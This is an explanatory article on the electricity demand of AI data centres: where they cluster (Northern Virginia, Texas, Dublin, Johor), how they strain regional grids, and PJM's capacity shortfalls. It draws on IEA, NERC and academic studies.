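# AI data centres, regional electricity demand and the uneven pressure to decarbonise

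## What does an AI data centre ask of an electricity grid?

An AI data centre is a facility built or equipped mainly to train AI models, or to run them for users, on dense racks of specialised chips. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment needs electricity too. The largest sites now rank among the biggest single customers on any power system. Companies have tended to build them near one another, so their effect on electricity supply, bills and emissions varies greatly by region.

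### Power, energy and peak demand

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity at a given moment, and energy is the amount it uses over time. A one-kilowatt (kW) heater that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). A thousand kilowatts make a megawatt (MW), and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW), which is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The common unit for a country's annual use is the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours.

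Load is the power that a customer or a whole region draws from the grid. Grids can store only a little of the electricity they carry, so generation has to match load from second to second. If generation falls short, the operator must cut some customers off. Planners therefore build for peak demand, the highest load the grid must meet, even if the peak lasts only a few hours on a very hot afternoon or a very cold evening. A region can have plenty of electricity over the year and still run short on those days.

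The link between a site's size and its yearly energy use is the load factor: the average power it draws divided by the maximum it can draw. Take a campus that can draw 1 GW and has a load factor of 80%. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.80 ≈ 7,000 GWh, or 7 TWh a year

An average US household uses roughly 10,000 to 11,000 kWh a year, so the campus uses about as much electricity annually as 640,000 to 700,000 American homes. The homes would have a higher peak demand, however. On a hot evening, with the air conditioning on, they would draw well above their combined yearly average of 0.8 GW, whereas the campus can never draw more than 1 GW. The campus still draws most of that 1 GW at four in the morning, when the homes use little.

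The 80% load factor is an assumption, and it is high for a new site. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics and forecasts, notes in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that operators install servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. At a load factor of 60%, the same campus would use 5.3 TWh. A utility that builds for the full gigawatt may wait years for demand to reach that level.

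Some of the power a data centre draws never reaches its computing equipment. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power that goes to computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. The best large sites achieve about 1.1 to 1.2, and older ones 1.5 to 1.7. With a PUE of 1.2, the example campus has about 830 MW for computing and uses the other 170 MW for cooling, power conversion and other overhead. Because PUE is a ratio, a site can improve it while consuming more power in total.

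Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, in grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour. The campus's 7 TWh would account for 350,000 tonnes a year at 50 grams, typical of a grid that runs on hydropower or nuclear plants, and 3.5 million tonnes at 500 grams, which a mix heavy in coal and gas can reach. Both intensities are averages over all the plants on a grid. Marginal emissions, the extra emissions that extra demand causes, can be much higher than the average, because wind farms and nuclear reactors usually already generate as much as they can, so a gas or coal plant often supplies the additional electricity.

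### Who does what on a grid

A utility bills customers and owns the local wires and, in some places, power plants and long-distance lines. A grid operator keeps generation and load in balance across a wider area, usually runs the wholesale market in which power plants sell, and studies whether the system can take on new plants and customers. Two American operators matter a great deal for AI: PJM, which covers 13 eastern states, including Virginia, and Washington, DC, and ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas. Some operators, including PJM, also hold capacity auctions, in which they pay power plants in advance to be available in a future year.

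Regulators approve what utilities may build and charge. In the United States, this is mainly the job of state commissions for retail bills and of a federal commission for most wholesale markets and interstate lines. A developer who wants to connect a data centre normally applies to the utility. The utility's engineers, joined by the grid operator's if the site is large, work out which lines and substations need reinforcing, and the regulator has a say in who pays. The technology company chooses the site, usually for its own reasons, and the utility, grid operator and regulator must either meet its timetable or make it wait.

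### How AI sites differ from other large customers

Grids have served very large customers for a century. An earlier IEA commentary, *What the data centre and AI boom could mean for the energy sector*, puts the power demand of a large data centre at about that of a steel mill with an electric arc furnace, but notes that steel mills are less likely to be built close together.

*AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026), a review from the University of Calgary, describes AI campuses sized in gigawatts and some planned developments above 10 GW, about the peak load of Switzerland. Developers announce more than they build, so plans on that scale deserve some suspicion. But even the sites that go ahead are far larger than an ordinary data centre of a few tens of megawatts.

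The second difference is power density. A rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, draws 7 to 10 kW in a traditional facility and 30 to 100 kW in an AI one, according to Huang and colleagues. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027, when one rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has announced racks of 600 kW. The 830 MW of computing in the example campus would supply around 100,000 conventional racks, but only about 1,400 of Nvidia's. Floor space therefore does little to limit how many megawatts a company can put on one plot of land, and electricity supply has become a tighter limit.

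These sites are also built quickly. The IEA found from satellite images that the capacity of purpose-built AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. Power equipment and grid connections take longer. A large transformer takes two to three years to arrive, a gas turbine can take about five, and in many places a new grid connection takes five to ten. A data centre can therefore be ready well before the power lines and plants needed to supply it. Much of the strain on grids comes from this mismatch, since the same load spread over fifteen years would be fairly routine to plan for.

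How steady an AI data centre's load is depends on the timescale. Over hours and days, it is steadier than most customers' loads, particularly if the site does training, the long computation that produces a model. Huang and colleagues describe power demand during training as consistently high. Inference, the running of a finished model for its users, draws less power on average, and its demand comes in bursts and follows the working day. Inference can account for up to 90% of the energy a popular model uses over its lifetime, so load is steadier at some sites than at others. A site that mostly answers users' requests may be busiest at the same hours as other electricity customers.

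A customer that uses electricity steadily has advantages for a grid. Power plants and lines cost about the same whether they are busy or idle, so a load that uses them around the clock spreads the cost over more kilowatt-hours. The IEA compares this to an airline that can lower its average fare on a route with high and reliable passenger numbers. This works where plants and lines have spare capacity, but where they are already full at peak times, a constant load adds to the peak.

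The same load can vary sharply over fractions of a second. The IEA reports repeated swings in server load of more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. These swings occur because thousands of chips compute in step, pause together to exchange results, and start again. The whole run also halts every so often to save its progress, which engineers call checkpointing. Power demand drops at each pause and jumps back afterwards. *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings*, an article in the trade publication New Power, highlights an IEA case in which a block of a data centre went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second.

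A jump of 24 MW is small for a big grid. But if demand from a 1 GW campus rose and fell by half its capacity every few seconds, the 500 MW swings, each equal to the output of a sizeable gas plant, could disturb voltage over a wide area and damage equipment. This would require the whole campus to work on one job in step, with nothing between the servers and the grid to smooth the load, and data centre operators have strong reasons of their own to prevent it. They can program the chips to keep busy during pauses, which wastes electricity, or smooth the load with batteries and capacitors. The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide could hold 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030. Batteries on that scale could also help a grid when supply is tightest, if data centre operators had a reason to offer them.

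### The world totals

Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, and the IEA projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of world demand. Their consumption grew by 17% in 2025. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50%, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030. Total world electricity demand rose by 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's news release *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

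A rough check supports the 3% figure. The IEA forecasts total demand of 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, and 950 TWh is 2.8% of that. In the same forecast, world demand grows by about 5,400 TWh from 2025 to 2030. Data centres would account for 465 TWh of the increase, less than a tenth. Industry, cooling and electric vehicles together contribute far more to the total.

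In *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, published in the middle of 2026, the agency raised its estimate of world electricity consumption in 2025 slightly, to 28,600 TWh, which makes the data centres' share that year 1.7%. Evans (2026) reported for Carbon Brief that the main scenarios in the agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*, published that November, had changed little from the year before, despite the oil and gas crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. Those scenarios cover the entire energy system and do not by themselves settle the figure for data centres, but they give no reason to reject 950 TWh.

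The IEA's projection of data centre electricity demand could prove much too high or too low. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by at least a factor of ten a year, and a simple text query now takes very little. But the IEA says that video generation and agents that carry out long tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request, and the number of users keeps growing. It is hard to predict which of these trends will have the larger effect. Until 2030, the agency thinks shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections make the faster-growth scenarios less likely. After that, it sees a greater chance that demand will exceed its projection. It projects that data centre emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of global emissions from electricity.

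AI's share of these figures is an estimate, because a utility's meter records only a building's total draw and many buildings run AI alongside other computing. Companies rarely publish the split, and Huang and colleagues observe that most statistical systems do not measure AI data centres separately. Analysts work from the number of specialised servers that manufacturers ship, the power each one draws and a guess at how heavily it is used. By this method, servers with AI-type chips accounted for about 15% of data-centre electricity in 2024. Totals for AI-focused data centres are higher because they include cooling and the ordinary servers on the same site. When figures for "AI's electricity use" seem to contradict each other, the reason is often that some cover only the AI servers and others cover the whole site.

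Data centres should reach only 3% of world electricity demand by 2030, but that total is almost irrelevant to any one grid. The same load can be a serious problem in one place and a minor one in another, partly because grids differ in size. A 1 GW campus would add about a tenth to the peak load of a system the size of Switzerland's, but little more than 1% to that of Texas, where the record is 85 GW. Campuses are also seldom built alone. Data centres already use more than 20% of all electricity in Ireland and more than 10% in at least five American states, according to the IEA's earlier commentary. How serious the problem is also depends on how much spare capacity the grid has, how clean its power is and how quickly it is getting cleaner, who pays for new plants and lines, and who lives next to them.

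## Where is AI computing built, and why does it cluster?

### Finding the AI data centres

No public register lists the world's AI data centres, so researchers have to piece together a map. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, started from more than 27,000 pieces of public evidence, including operators' websites, government and utility records, certification documents and press reports. After matching records of the same site and merging the buildings of each campus, they had 9,946 data centres of all kinds.

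It was harder to tell which of these do AI work, because operators rarely disclose it. The researchers found some sign of AI at 451 sites. At 181 of them, the evidence was specific enough to confirm AI hardware, AI work or a building made for AI.

Xie and colleagues treat the 181 confirmed AI sites as positive examples and the rest as unlabelled, rather than as sites without AI, a method known as positive-unlabelled learning. If they had marked the rest as "not AI", their model would have learned to recognise owners who publicise AI, and would have missed identical buildings whose owners do not. The model identifies physical features that confirmed sites tend to share, such as high power capacity, dense racks and liquid cooling, and turns them into threshold rules. The researchers tested each rule on companies left out of the model's training data. A rule would score 5 if 20% of the sites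 it picked out were confirmed AI sites, compared with 4% of all the test sites. A score of 1 would be no better than chance.

Borderline sites count only in part. The researchers re-ran the classification 5,000 times with small random changes, and a site classified as AI in 60% of the runs adds 60% of its electricity to the total. They used a reported figure for a site's power if they could find one, and otherwise estimated it from the number of racks, the floor area or, when they had nothing better, the number of chips. They also discounted planned projects according to how far along each was.

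### The map in 2024 and 2030

The inventory lists 13.8 GW of AI capacity for 2024, of which 9.2 GW (67%) is in the United States. Texas (1.9 GW), Virginia (1.8 GW) and Tennessee (1.1 GW) have the most of any state. The sites used much less than their capacity, consuming 57 TWh that year, an average draw of about 6.5 GW.

Announced plans would bring the total to 48.5 GW by 2030, with 35.3 GW, or 73%, in the United States. China follows with 2.5 GW and the United Kingdom with 1.4 GW. Texas alone would have 12.1 GW, more than any country outside the United States. The next largest states would be Louisiana (3.8 GW), Pennsylvania (3.6 GW) and Virginia (3.0 GW).

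All other countries together would have 13.2 GW, only slightly more than Texas.

Capacity is just as concentrated by site. Only 391 facilities, 4% of the inventory, count as AI-oriented in 2030, but they hold 29% of the inventory's total capacity. Four campuses account for 10.1 GW, a fifth of the world's AI capacity: Project Matador and Stargate Abilene in Texas, Hyperion in Louisiana and Wildcat Ridge in Pennsylvania.

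### How far to trust the map

The inventory's estimate of AI electricity use could be too high or too low. Its AI-oriented category includes mixed sites, where ordinary computing may use much of the power, and leaves out AI sites that show no outward sign of their purpose. The uncertainty range for electricity use in 2024, 55 to 59 TWh, is narrow because it does not cover errors in identifying which sites run AI.

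Public evidence is also easier to find in some countries than in others. Data centres used 100 TWh of electricity in China and 180 TWh in the United States in 2024, according to Columbia Business School (2026), which also notes that China's state-led clusters are moving inland. Yet in the 2030 map, China has 7% as much AI capacity as the United States. A shortage of advanced chips probably explains part of that gap, and less public disclosure may explain some of the rest. The United States would still lead if the map had missed a good deal of capacity elsewhere, but the 73% figure might change.

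The 2030 figures are also weak because many of the projects may never be built. On 21 October 2026, the council of Archbald, a small borough in Pennsylvania, unanimously refused zoning for Wildcat Ridge, a data centre campus of 14 buildings (Bolus, *Archbald council unanimously denies zoning for hyperscale data center campus in borough*, 2026). The campus would need 1.6 GW (Marcellus Drilling News, *NEPA Town Kills 1.6 GW Wildcat Ridge Data Center Campus, 7-0 Vote*, 2026). If Xie and colleagues count it at about that size, it makes up more than two-fifths of Pennsylvania's total for 2030. The project could still go ahead, because the developer appealed the refusal in court in November (Bolus, *Data center developer appeals Archbald Borough Council's decision to deny zoning*, 2026).

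Project Matador is progressing slowly for its size. Its developer, Fermi America, signed its first anchor customer only in August 2026, and Bleeker (2026) warned in *Fermi Lands Its First Anchor Customer And Names A CEO* that the company's cash was running down. A Russian trade report, ServerNews' *AMD поможет Fermi построить колоссальный ИИ-кампус Project Matador в Техасе* (2026), puts the first phase at 222 MW of computing power. The four largest campuses in the inventory average 2.5 GW.

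A stricter count by the research group Epoch AI gives a somewhat different list. It includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin first among planned sites, with 2.3 GW of computing power by 2028. Hyperion is fourth, at 1.6 GW, and neither Matador nor Wildcat Ridge is in the top five. As in the other count, the largest planned sites are in the United States, including all of Epoch AI's top five. The largest site already running is one that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1 GW. Abilene is third among running sites, at 0.8 GW. Epoch AI's estimates are rough, and about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

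### Why data centres gather in the same places

The first clusters formed near exchange points, where long-distance fibre-optic cables meet and networks exchange traffic. A data centre near an exchange can reach many networks quickly and cheaply. Most large exchanges developed in or near big cities, so a site with good fibre was usually close to users as well. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, ranks fibre and exchange points just behind power among developers' priorities.

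Existing data centres then attract more. A hub has electricians, suppliers and officials who have handled such projects before. Cloud companies also keep copies of customers' data in several buildings so that a fire in one does not stop the service. These buildings must be fairly close together to keep the copies synchronised. The IEA defines a cluster as at least 500 MW of data centres within a radius of 100 km, and finds that about 60% of world capacity is in clusters. Existing clusters will take about 65% of the capacity under construction and nearly 55% of what companies have announced but not begun. Much of the rest will form new clusters. If every announced project went ahead, the share of world capacity in clusters would pass 70%.

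New clusters form partly because large campuses need a lot of land. Wildcat Ridge would have covered 578 acres, and few plots of that size remain in the older hubs. Developers still build near cities, though. The IEA examined 21 AI sites in the United States, each planned at between 600 MW and 5 GW, and found that 19 were within 65 km of the centre of a city with at least 100,000 people. Workers, roads, fibre and strong power lines are easier to find there.

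Electricity prices affect the choice of site less than the size of the bill might suggest. The 1 GW campus described earlier uses 7 TWh a year, so a price one cent lower per kilowatt-hour saves $70 million annually. But the IEA puts planned investment in some of the largest sites at $20 billion to $50 billion, and a developer investing that much will often pay more for electricity to open a year sooner.

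Ma goes further, arguing from American county data for 2010 to 2024 that plentiful power is not the main reason data centres locate where they do. In those data, new generating capacity tends to follow data centres. A 2.7-fold increase in a county's data-centre floor area is associated with about 2 to 3 MW more new capacity, and the result holds when Ma compares capacity with the previous year's floor area. This is weak evidence about why developers choose a county. Ma concedes that a developer may choose one because it expects a power plant there, and grids carry electricity across county lines. The data also end in 2024, when the rush for power had barely begun.

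Tax breaks can be worth more than cheap power because servers are expensive and need frequent replacement. A 6% sales tax on $10 billion of equipment would cost $600 million, more than eight years of savings from electricity that is one cent cheaper. According to the Pew Research Center, many American states offer financial incentives and faster permits in the hope of gaining construction jobs, local tax revenue and later business. But when neighbouring states offer similar deals, the incentives may do more to lower a developer's costs than to change its choice of region.

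Data centres need less energy for cooling in cool climates, which helps the Nordic countries attract them. But climate cannot be the deciding factor, since Texas and Malaysia are hot and among the fastest-growing locations. Permits can be decisive, as in Archbald, and governments also influence location by requiring companies to keep certain data within the country. The IEA also includes physical security as a factor, after the 2026 conflict in the Middle East exposed data centres to attack.

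A data centre can be ready long before its grid connection, so the wait for power is now the main constraint in many places. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts the current wait at five to seven years in Northern Virginia and reports waits of more than ten years in the United Kingdom. A developer who can get 500 MW in two years may accept a site with poorer fibre, more expensive land and a hotter climate.

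Long waits also encourage developers to apply in several places at once, which makes demand look larger than it is. The IEA reports that connection requests in Alberta, Canada, reached 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and that the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 GW. Some of those requests were probably for projects that companies were also proposing elsewhere.

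### Training can move more freely than serving users

The chips in a training run work in sync, so they have to sit close together, usually on one campus. The location of the campus matters much less because no user is waiting for an answer, and companies can build where they find land and power. They also have a strong reason to build large sites, which make it easier to train more capable models, according to Epoch AI. It finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

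Distance from users matters more when a company serves a finished model than when it trains one, but how much it matters depends on the service. Light in a fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km and back. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice this delay, so a site in West Texas can serve New York. A live voice conversation allows less delay, and an AI system that repeatedly consults a company's database works faster if it runs near that database. Data localisation rules can also require the work to stay in a particular country. In their model, Qu and colleagues similarly separate work that must stay within a set delay from work that can go anywhere on the fibre network.

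AI data centres have more choice of location than ordinary ones, but many of the sites in the IEA's sample are still near cities. One possible reason is that a company that builds a remote campus for training may later want to use it for customers, and good fibre makes that easier.

### What six companies' plans suggest

In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected corporate reports, policy documents and news from 2015 to 2025 on Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple. They then used a language model to predict where each firm would expand by 2030. They expect North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region to hold more than 90% of these firms' AI computing capacity. Fewer than ten states and countries, led by Oregon, Virginia, Iowa, Texas and Ireland, would account for nearly two-thirds of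 the firms' data-centre electricity demand.

Chen and colleagues find that the firms choose sites for different reasons. Amazon spreads its sites most widely, following markets and existing infrastructure. Microsoft and Oracle tend to build where regulation and tax incentives are favourable, Google and Meta where there is renewable power and good network connections, and Apple on American grids with plenty of renewable power.

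These findings are a better guide to what companies say about location than to where new capacity will be built. The method gives a region a higher probability if the texts mention it in a positive tone, and press releases are usually positive. As printed, the formula can produce a negative probability, because the tone score runs from −1 to +1. The method also divides each firm's existing demand among regions by number of sites, so a small building counts as much as a campus.

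The choice of firms also leaves out specialist developers such as Crusoe and Fermi America, as well as xAI, now part of SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the second-largest operating AI site by Epoch AI's count. These omissions help explain why Oregon and Iowa, both long-standing cloud locations, rank so high here, while Louisiana and Pennsylvania are near the top of Xie and colleagues' map for 2030. Both studies find heavy concentration and a large role for Texas and Virginia. The inventory is the stronger evidence for new AI campuses because it starts from individual sites.

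### Four clusters compared

Northern Virginia became a hub because the internet's networks met there early. In 1992, network companies set up MAE-East, one of the first large exchange points, in the suburbs of Washington. AOL, then a leading internet provider, moved its headquarters to nearby Loudoun County a few years later, and Amazon opened its first cloud region in the area in 2006. *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (2025), a modelling study of PJM, attributes the area's continuing appeal to its undersea cables and fibre and to its well-connected transmission network. Qu and colleagues report that the cluster now has about 13% of the world's operating data-centre capacity, and the IEA expects practically all new projects in the area to be built inside or right beside it. But in Xie and colleagues' figures, Virginia's share of world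 AI capacity falls from 13% in 2024 to 6% in 2030, because AI capacity grows much faster in other states.

Texas has an older cluster around Dallas, but most of its growth is in new places. The IEA expects new clusters near Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin, and others far from large cities but close to energy supplies. Developers find land and cheap wind, solar and gas power there, and Chen and colleagues credit the grid with efficient connection procedures. The state's AI capacity would rise more than sixfold between 2024 and 2030, and its share of the world total would rise from 14% to 25%. ERCOT has received connection requests from data centres for 160 GW, which the IEA says is twice the world's existing capacity in large cloud and rented data centres. Most of the requested capacity will not be built by 2030, but Texas would lead the inventory even if a good part of its 12.1 GW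 fell through.

Dublin became a European base for American technology companies because Ireland offered a low corporate tax rate, European Union membership, an English-speaking workforce, undersea cables and mild weather that suits cooling. Amazon and Microsoft both opened large data centres there before 2010, and others followed. Dublin is therefore mainly a cloud cluster that has taken on AI work. Despite Ireland's small size, it is one of Europe's five main hubs, along with Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam and Paris. Limits on new grid connections around the city have since made expansion difficult. The IEA finds that Europe's planned capacity is more widely spread than that of the United States or Asia.

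Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, owes its data-centre growth largely to Singapore's lack of space and power. Singapore was already one of Asia's main data-centre hubs, with many undersea cables and regional headquarters, but it is a small island that generates most of its electricity from imported gas. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and since 2022 has approved only limited new capacity. Developers could build in Johor on cheaper land, with more power available, and still reach Singapore's networks in a few milliseconds. Xie and colleagues project that AI data centres' electricity use will rise 8.1-fold in Malaysia between 2024 and 2030, but by only 58% in Singapore. The Malaysian figure covers the whole country, including the area around Kuala Lumpur, so Johor's growth could be faster or slower.

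## When does a cluster of data centres strain its regional grid?

Clusters like those in Northern Virginia, Dublin and Johor can strain a grid when the region has too few power plants to meet peak demand, too few lines to bring power into the area, or local equipment that is too small for a new campus. A cluster can also disturb the grid by switching off all at once. Building more power plants solves only the first of these problems.

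### Too little generation at peak

A grid's reserve margin is the amount by which the capacity of its available power plants exceeds the highest demand planners expect. A grid with 115 GW of plants and an expected peak of 100 GW has a reserve margin of 15%. It needs this surplus because plants break down and because a heatwave or cold spell can push demand above the forecast. PJM aims for enough reserves to limit shortages to about one day in ten years.

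If new data centres add 5 GW to the peak, the margin in this example falls to 9.5%. The grid still has far more plants than it needs on an ordinary day, but the risk of a shortage rises on the few days a year when demand is extreme and several plants are out of service. To get back to 15%, the region has to add 5.75 GW of capacity, or more if the new plants are wind or solar farms, which may produce little when supply is tightest. PJM allows for this by counting each plant at its "unforced capacity", which is its maximum output discounted for how well it is likely to perform when the risk is highest.

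A steady load adds to demand in every season, including when a grid has little spare capacity. Peak demand in PJM will grow by 2.4% a year in summer and 2.7% a year in winter over the next 20 years, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026). Winter peaks often come around dawn, when solar farms produce little or nothing, so even a grid with plenty of solar power on summer afternoons can run short.

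Batteries help with short peaks but less with long ones. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, raised this problem in its assessment for the winter of 2025–26. Texas has many batteries that can cover a few hours of high demand, but if data centres keep demand high all night, the batteries have less chance to recharge during a storm that lasts several days. Across North America, NERC found that expected winter peak demand had risen by 20 GW in a year, faster than supply.

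### Too few lines or too little local equipment

A region can have enough power plants and still be unable to get their electricity to the data centres. A transmission line heats up and sags as it carries more power, so each line has a limit. Operators must also leave spare capacity on the lines, because when one fails, its power shifts at once to the others. Two lines that can each carry 1 GW can therefore deliver only about 1 GW safely. Once a cluster's demand reaches that limit, new plants on the far side of the lines can't safely supply it with more power.

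Northern Virginia's grid reached its limit in 2022, when the local utility, Dominion Energy, warned developers in eastern Loudoun County that it would have to delay new connections because the area lacked power lines rather than power plants. Transmission remains a problem there, and PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists Dominion's zone among the areas where late transmission upgrades significantly affected import limits.

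Closer to the campus, the bottleneck may be a substation, where transformers step high-voltage power down to a level the site can use. The substation needs spare transformer capacity in case one unit fails, and circuit breakers strong enough to interrupt the surge of current in a short circuit. Each new power plant or line nearby can increase that surge, so a utility may have to replace breakers that still work. These upgrades are small compared with a new transmission line, but a late transformer can delay an otherwise finished campus.

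### When many sites switch off together

Data centres protect their servers from grid disturbances. If the voltage dips, batteries take over within milliseconds, and diesel generators start if the trouble continues. The servers keep running, but the grid suddenly loses a large load.

Power plants then briefly produce more than customers use. The surplus speeds up their generators, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 cycles a second in North America, or 50 in Europe. Voltage can rise too. If either goes too high, power plants disconnect to protect themselves, and the surplus can become a shortage within seconds.

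On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge arrester, a device that protects against lightning, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. The line's protective equipment disconnected it and tried several times to reconnect it, as designed, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. At many data centres, backup systems switch to backup power after three such dips in a minute and stay there until a technician switches them back. About 60 data centres, with a combined load of 1,500 MW, left the grid this way without instruction from its operators.

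NERC's review of the incident found that the frequency rose only to 60.047 cycles a second. Operators had to take equipment out of service to bring the voltage down, and some of the load took hours to return, but other customers kept their power. The outcome was mild largely because Virginia belongs to an interconnected grid that covers most of eastern North America and can absorb a loss of that size. Clustering is still a risk, because sites near one another experience the same dip at the same moment and, if their backup systems have similar settings, react in the same way. A cluster several times larger, or the same cluster on a smaller grid, could do much more harm.

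Training runs can also endanger a grid by causing rapid swings in power demand. Power in a grid oscillates between distant groups of generators at natural frequencies. If demand from several campuses rises and falls at one of those frequencies, it can make the oscillation stronger.

### The same gigawatt in Ireland and in Texas

A 1 GW campus would add little more than 1% to the record peak demand of 85 GW in Texas, where the peak has sometimes risen by several gigawatts from one summer to the next. The same campus would add about 17% to Ireland's peak of about 6 GW. To serve that single customer, Ireland would have to find more than a gigawatt of dependable capacity, equivalent to two or three large gas-fired units.

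The campus's annual 7 TWh is about as much electricity as all of Ireland's data centres used in 2024. They accounted for 22% of the country's metered electricity that year, up from 5% in 2015, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. Adding one such campus in Ireland would therefore roughly double the electricity its data centres use.

A sudden disconnection is also more dangerous on a smaller grid. The island of Ireland is linked to Britain only by undersea direct-current cables, which do not steady its frequency automatically as an ordinary connection would. Its operators would have to manage the loss of a gigawatt of load largely with the island's own resources, perhaps on a mild night when demand is far below its peak. Texas also runs a separate grid, but a much larger one. ERCOT's engineers estimate that it could lose about 2.6 GW of load at once before the frequency reached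 a dangerous level. By that estimate, it could cope with losing one 1 GW campus but not three at once.

### The Power Stress Index

Chen and colleagues, whose forecast of six companies' sites appears in the previous section, try to express regional strain as a single number. Their Power Stress Index for a region is:

data-centre electricity use in a year ÷ electricity supply in the region in that year

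The researchers calculate the index for 2030, assuming that each region's supply keeps growing at the rate of the five years to 2024. They regard scores above 0.25 as a sign of stress and those above 0.40 as extreme. Ireland scores close to 0.5 and Oregon more than 0.25. Virginia, Nebraska and Washington state are between 0.20 and 0.30, and Texas, Japan and Australia are below 0.10.

Chen and colleagues describe the supply figure in their formula as generating capacity, but their data are in terawatt-hours, which measure the energy that plants generate over a year. They justify their thresholds with guidance about a load's share of capacity, which can be very different from its share of generation. For example, a grid with 10 GW of plants that run at 40% of their maximum on average generates 35 TWh a year. A 1 GW campus that uses 7 TWh a year would equal 10% of that grid's capacity but 20%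 of its generation. Applying a capacity threshold to the share of generation would make the grid look twice as stressed as it is.

An annual total also doesn't show when demand peaks. A region with spare capacity on the winter morning when demand is highest gets the same score as one with none. The index also leaves out imports and the lines that carry them. Oregon trades electricity across the western grid, so its own generation is a poor measure of the power available to its data centres. Virginia relies heavily on power from its neighbours, so its transmission lines matter as much as its power plants.

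The scores look doubtful when compared with measured demand, and Virginia's appears too low. Data centres in Dominion's zone, which covers most of the state and a small part of North Carolina, drew 5,563 MW at the July 2025 peak, according to figures PJM (2026) published to check its forecasts. At a load factor of 80%, that is about 39 TWh a year. Virginia's plants generate roughly 100 TWh a year, so the state would already have scored about 0.4 in 2025, well above the 0.20 to 0.30 that Chen and colleagues project for 2030. Their projection is lower partly because they count only six companies.

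Ireland's score may be too high. It implies that the same six companies will use more than 15 TWh there in 2030, over twice what all the country's data centres used in 2024. That would be very fast growth for a country whose main hub has limited new connections. Ireland probably does face much more strain than Texas, as the index indicates, but its smaller grid is enough to explain that.

### Why Texas scores well while developers avoid its grid

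Texas generates more electricity than any other state, so even a large load is a small fraction of its total. The six companies in the index also account for only part of the AI capacity that developers plan there. If developers built all 12.1 GW that Xie and colleagues list for Texas in 2030, it would use about 85 TWh a year at a load factor of 80%, or roughly 0.15 of what the state generates today, before counting ordinary data centres. Generation in Texas is growing, so the score in 2030 would be somewhat lower, but the state could still leave the relaxed group.

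A low score would not help a developer much. A campus needs a line and a substation that can deliver hundreds of megawatts to one plot of land by a certain date, and a state can have ample generation without having either in the right place. Many developers in Texas therefore plan to generate power on site, mostly from gas, rather than wait for the grid.

State totals also don't show that a state may have more than one grid. Project Matador, one of the largest campuses planned in Texas, is near Amarillo in the Panhandle. That area is mostly in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid that stretches north to the Canadian border, rather than in ERCOT. A campus with its own power plants can still affect the grid. If it wants a backup connection, the utility may have to keep lines and plants ready in case the site's generators fail.

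### PJM's shortfall

The best-documented shortage is in PJM, where data centres account for more than 7% of electricity use. PJM's last two capacity auctions fell well short of their target.

| Year of supply | Auction held | Result against target | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | About 210 MW short | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | 6,517 MW short | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | 6,831 MW short | 14.7% |

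The gap for 2026/27 was so small that PJM counts the target as met, with no excess. For 2027/28, PJM (2025) first announced a shortfall of 6,623 MW and later revised it slightly. The shortfall in the July 2026 auction is about 4% of the capacity PJM wanted, and the reserve margin is well below the 20% target. PJM (2026) expects to operate with slimmer reserves and greater risk, though blackouts are not certain.

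PJM attributes the shortage mainly to timing. Between 2011 and 2023, 54 GW of power plants closed, mostly without harm, because new gas plants replaced them and demand was flat. By the time data-centre demand began to rise quickly, the surplus was gone. A gigawatt of new load can now arrive in 12 to 18 months, much faster than a large power plant can be built. New plants and upgrades to existing ones contributed only 525 MW to the July auction, while the peak demand PJM had to plan for rose by 1,375 MW, largely because of data centres and other large customers.

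Critics put more of the blame on PJM's slow process for connecting power plants. PJM replies that developers have cancelled agreements for 24 GW of approved projects since 2020, and that another 57 GW have a connection agreement or an offer of one. Many of those projects are waiting for equipment or local permits. But PJM acknowledges that plants able to open by June 2027 had probably applied between 2015 and 2021, under the old process. A developer who saw demand rising in 2024 therefore had little chance of opening a plant by then, so the critics' complaint has some merit even if the process is faster today.

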